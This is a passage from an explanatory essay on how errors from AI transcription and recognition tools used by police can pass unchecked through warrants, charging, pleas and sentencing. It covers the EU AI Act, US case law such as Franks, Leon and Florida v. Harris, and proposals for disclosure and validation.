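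The European Union's AI Act sorts law-enforcement systems by risk. Since February 2025, it has banned some uses and required suitable training for staff who use AI. For example, police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile, and they may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems include stated accuracy levels, record-keeping and human oversight designed with automation bias in mind. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for police systems.

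The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes systems for judging the reliability of evidence. It does not mention transcription or report-writing, and a supplier could argue that such tools only do preparatory work, which the Act partly exempts. The tool that invented "Mill Street" might therefore not have to meet the accuracy requirements even after they take effect.

### Leads, warrants, charges and pleas

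Most of these controls come too late for the investigator's first decisions. No American rule requires her to test the tool before sending a car. The Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to warrant applications, and neither Rule 707 nor Bellin's hearsay rule would change that. The redraft of Rule 707 has "Presented at Trial" in its title.

The judge asks only whether the facts in the application create a fair probability of finding evidence. The sentence "the caller gave his address as Mill Street" leaves out both the tool and the noise, so a judge who reads it in an application has no reason to ask how often the tool is wrong on calls that noisy.

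The warrant is difficult to challenge afterwards. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must show that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. An officer who honestly believed the transcript was neither lying nor reckless. Even if a court later finds the warrant invalid, *United States v. Leon* (1984) usually lets prosecutors use what the police found, provided the officers reasonably relied on the warrant. If officers find a gun in the house, the prosecution can present it at trial without mentioning the transcript, so no judge has occasion to ask whether the tool works.

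Charging decisions depend on the prosecutor. In England and Wales, prosecutors must consider whether there is any reason to doubt the accuracy of the evidence, but their code sets no error rate. American grand juries hear evidence without a judge applying the rules of evidence, and usually without the defence present. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings and a person was indicted. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication became public when the informant was sentenced. Nobody has established that AI produced the recordings, but the grand jury would have been no better able to check them if it had.

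In 2012 the Supreme Court said that guilty pleas accounted for 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state ones. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up the hearing at which a judge might have excluded the evidence. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the court held that prosecutors need not disclose, before a plea, everything that might discredit their witnesses. So a defendant may have to decide whether to plead guilty without knowing that a key sentence in the police report came from a model.

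Roadside drug tests show how a preliminary result can lead to a conviction when sound validation comes too late. Officers use cheap chemical kits that change colour, and a laboratory is supposed to confirm the result. In Harris County, Texas, courts have cleared more than a hundred people who pleaded guilty to drug offences before laboratory tests found no illegal drugs. Many were in jail and had been offered a short sentence if they pleaded quickly.

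Sentencing is another stage at which the rules of evidence don't apply. In 2025 an Arizona judge watched an AI-generated video in which a dead man appeared to address his killer. The victim's family had made the video, and everyone knew it was artificial. IBTimes UK has since reported that an Arizona court overturned the sentence.

### Proposals to close the gap

The easiest remedy would be to require officers to disclose AI use in warrant applications. They could name the tool and state whether anyone had listened to the recording. Busy judges might start skipping a standard warning, so attaching the few seconds of audio that contain the address would be better. Disclosure would also make *Franks* more useful, because an officer who deliberately left out the tool would have misled the judge.

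Judges could ask for test results too, and there is a precedent in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), where the Supreme Court considered whether a drug-detection dog's alert justified a search. Florida's highest court had insisted on records of the dog's performance in the field. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because nobody knows how many drugs a dog misses in real searches, and because a dog that alerts where no drugs are found may have smelled drugs that were there recently. It thought controlled tests were a better measure, and said that defendants must be able to challenge them. That reasoning suits a transcription model well. But the court refused to impose a fixed checklist, so legislators would probably have to set any specific error limit for warrants.

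Earlier disclosure to the defence would help in cases that end in pleas. New York generally requires prosecutors to hand over their evidence before a plea offer expires. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the facial recognition system used to identify him, including its error rates, even though the match had served only as a lead. Prosecutors object that such requests are slow and that suppliers keep their software secret. The requests are slow, but a police force that has already tested the tool can send the same results in every case, and a defendant needs those results more than the source code.

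Another proposal is to forbid serious action based on an output alone. Detroit has agreed not to make arrests solely on facial recognition results, and the EU's high-risk rules contain a similar ban covering results from searches of recorded images. Such a rule is easy to understand and doesn't require a police department to run tests. But officers can satisfy it with evidence that the output has already influenced, as they did when they put Robert Williams's picture in a line-up.

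The strictest proposal is to require validation before a police force uses a tool at all, as the White House policy does for federal agencies. Police could fairly object that they act on anonymous tips every day without validating the callers, but a transcript, unlike a tip, looks like a record of what somebody said. Cost is a stronger objection, because a department with ten officers can't label thousands of recordings. A state laboratory could test each product once on calls from across the state and publish the results by type of call. The small department would then only have to check that its own calls are similar.
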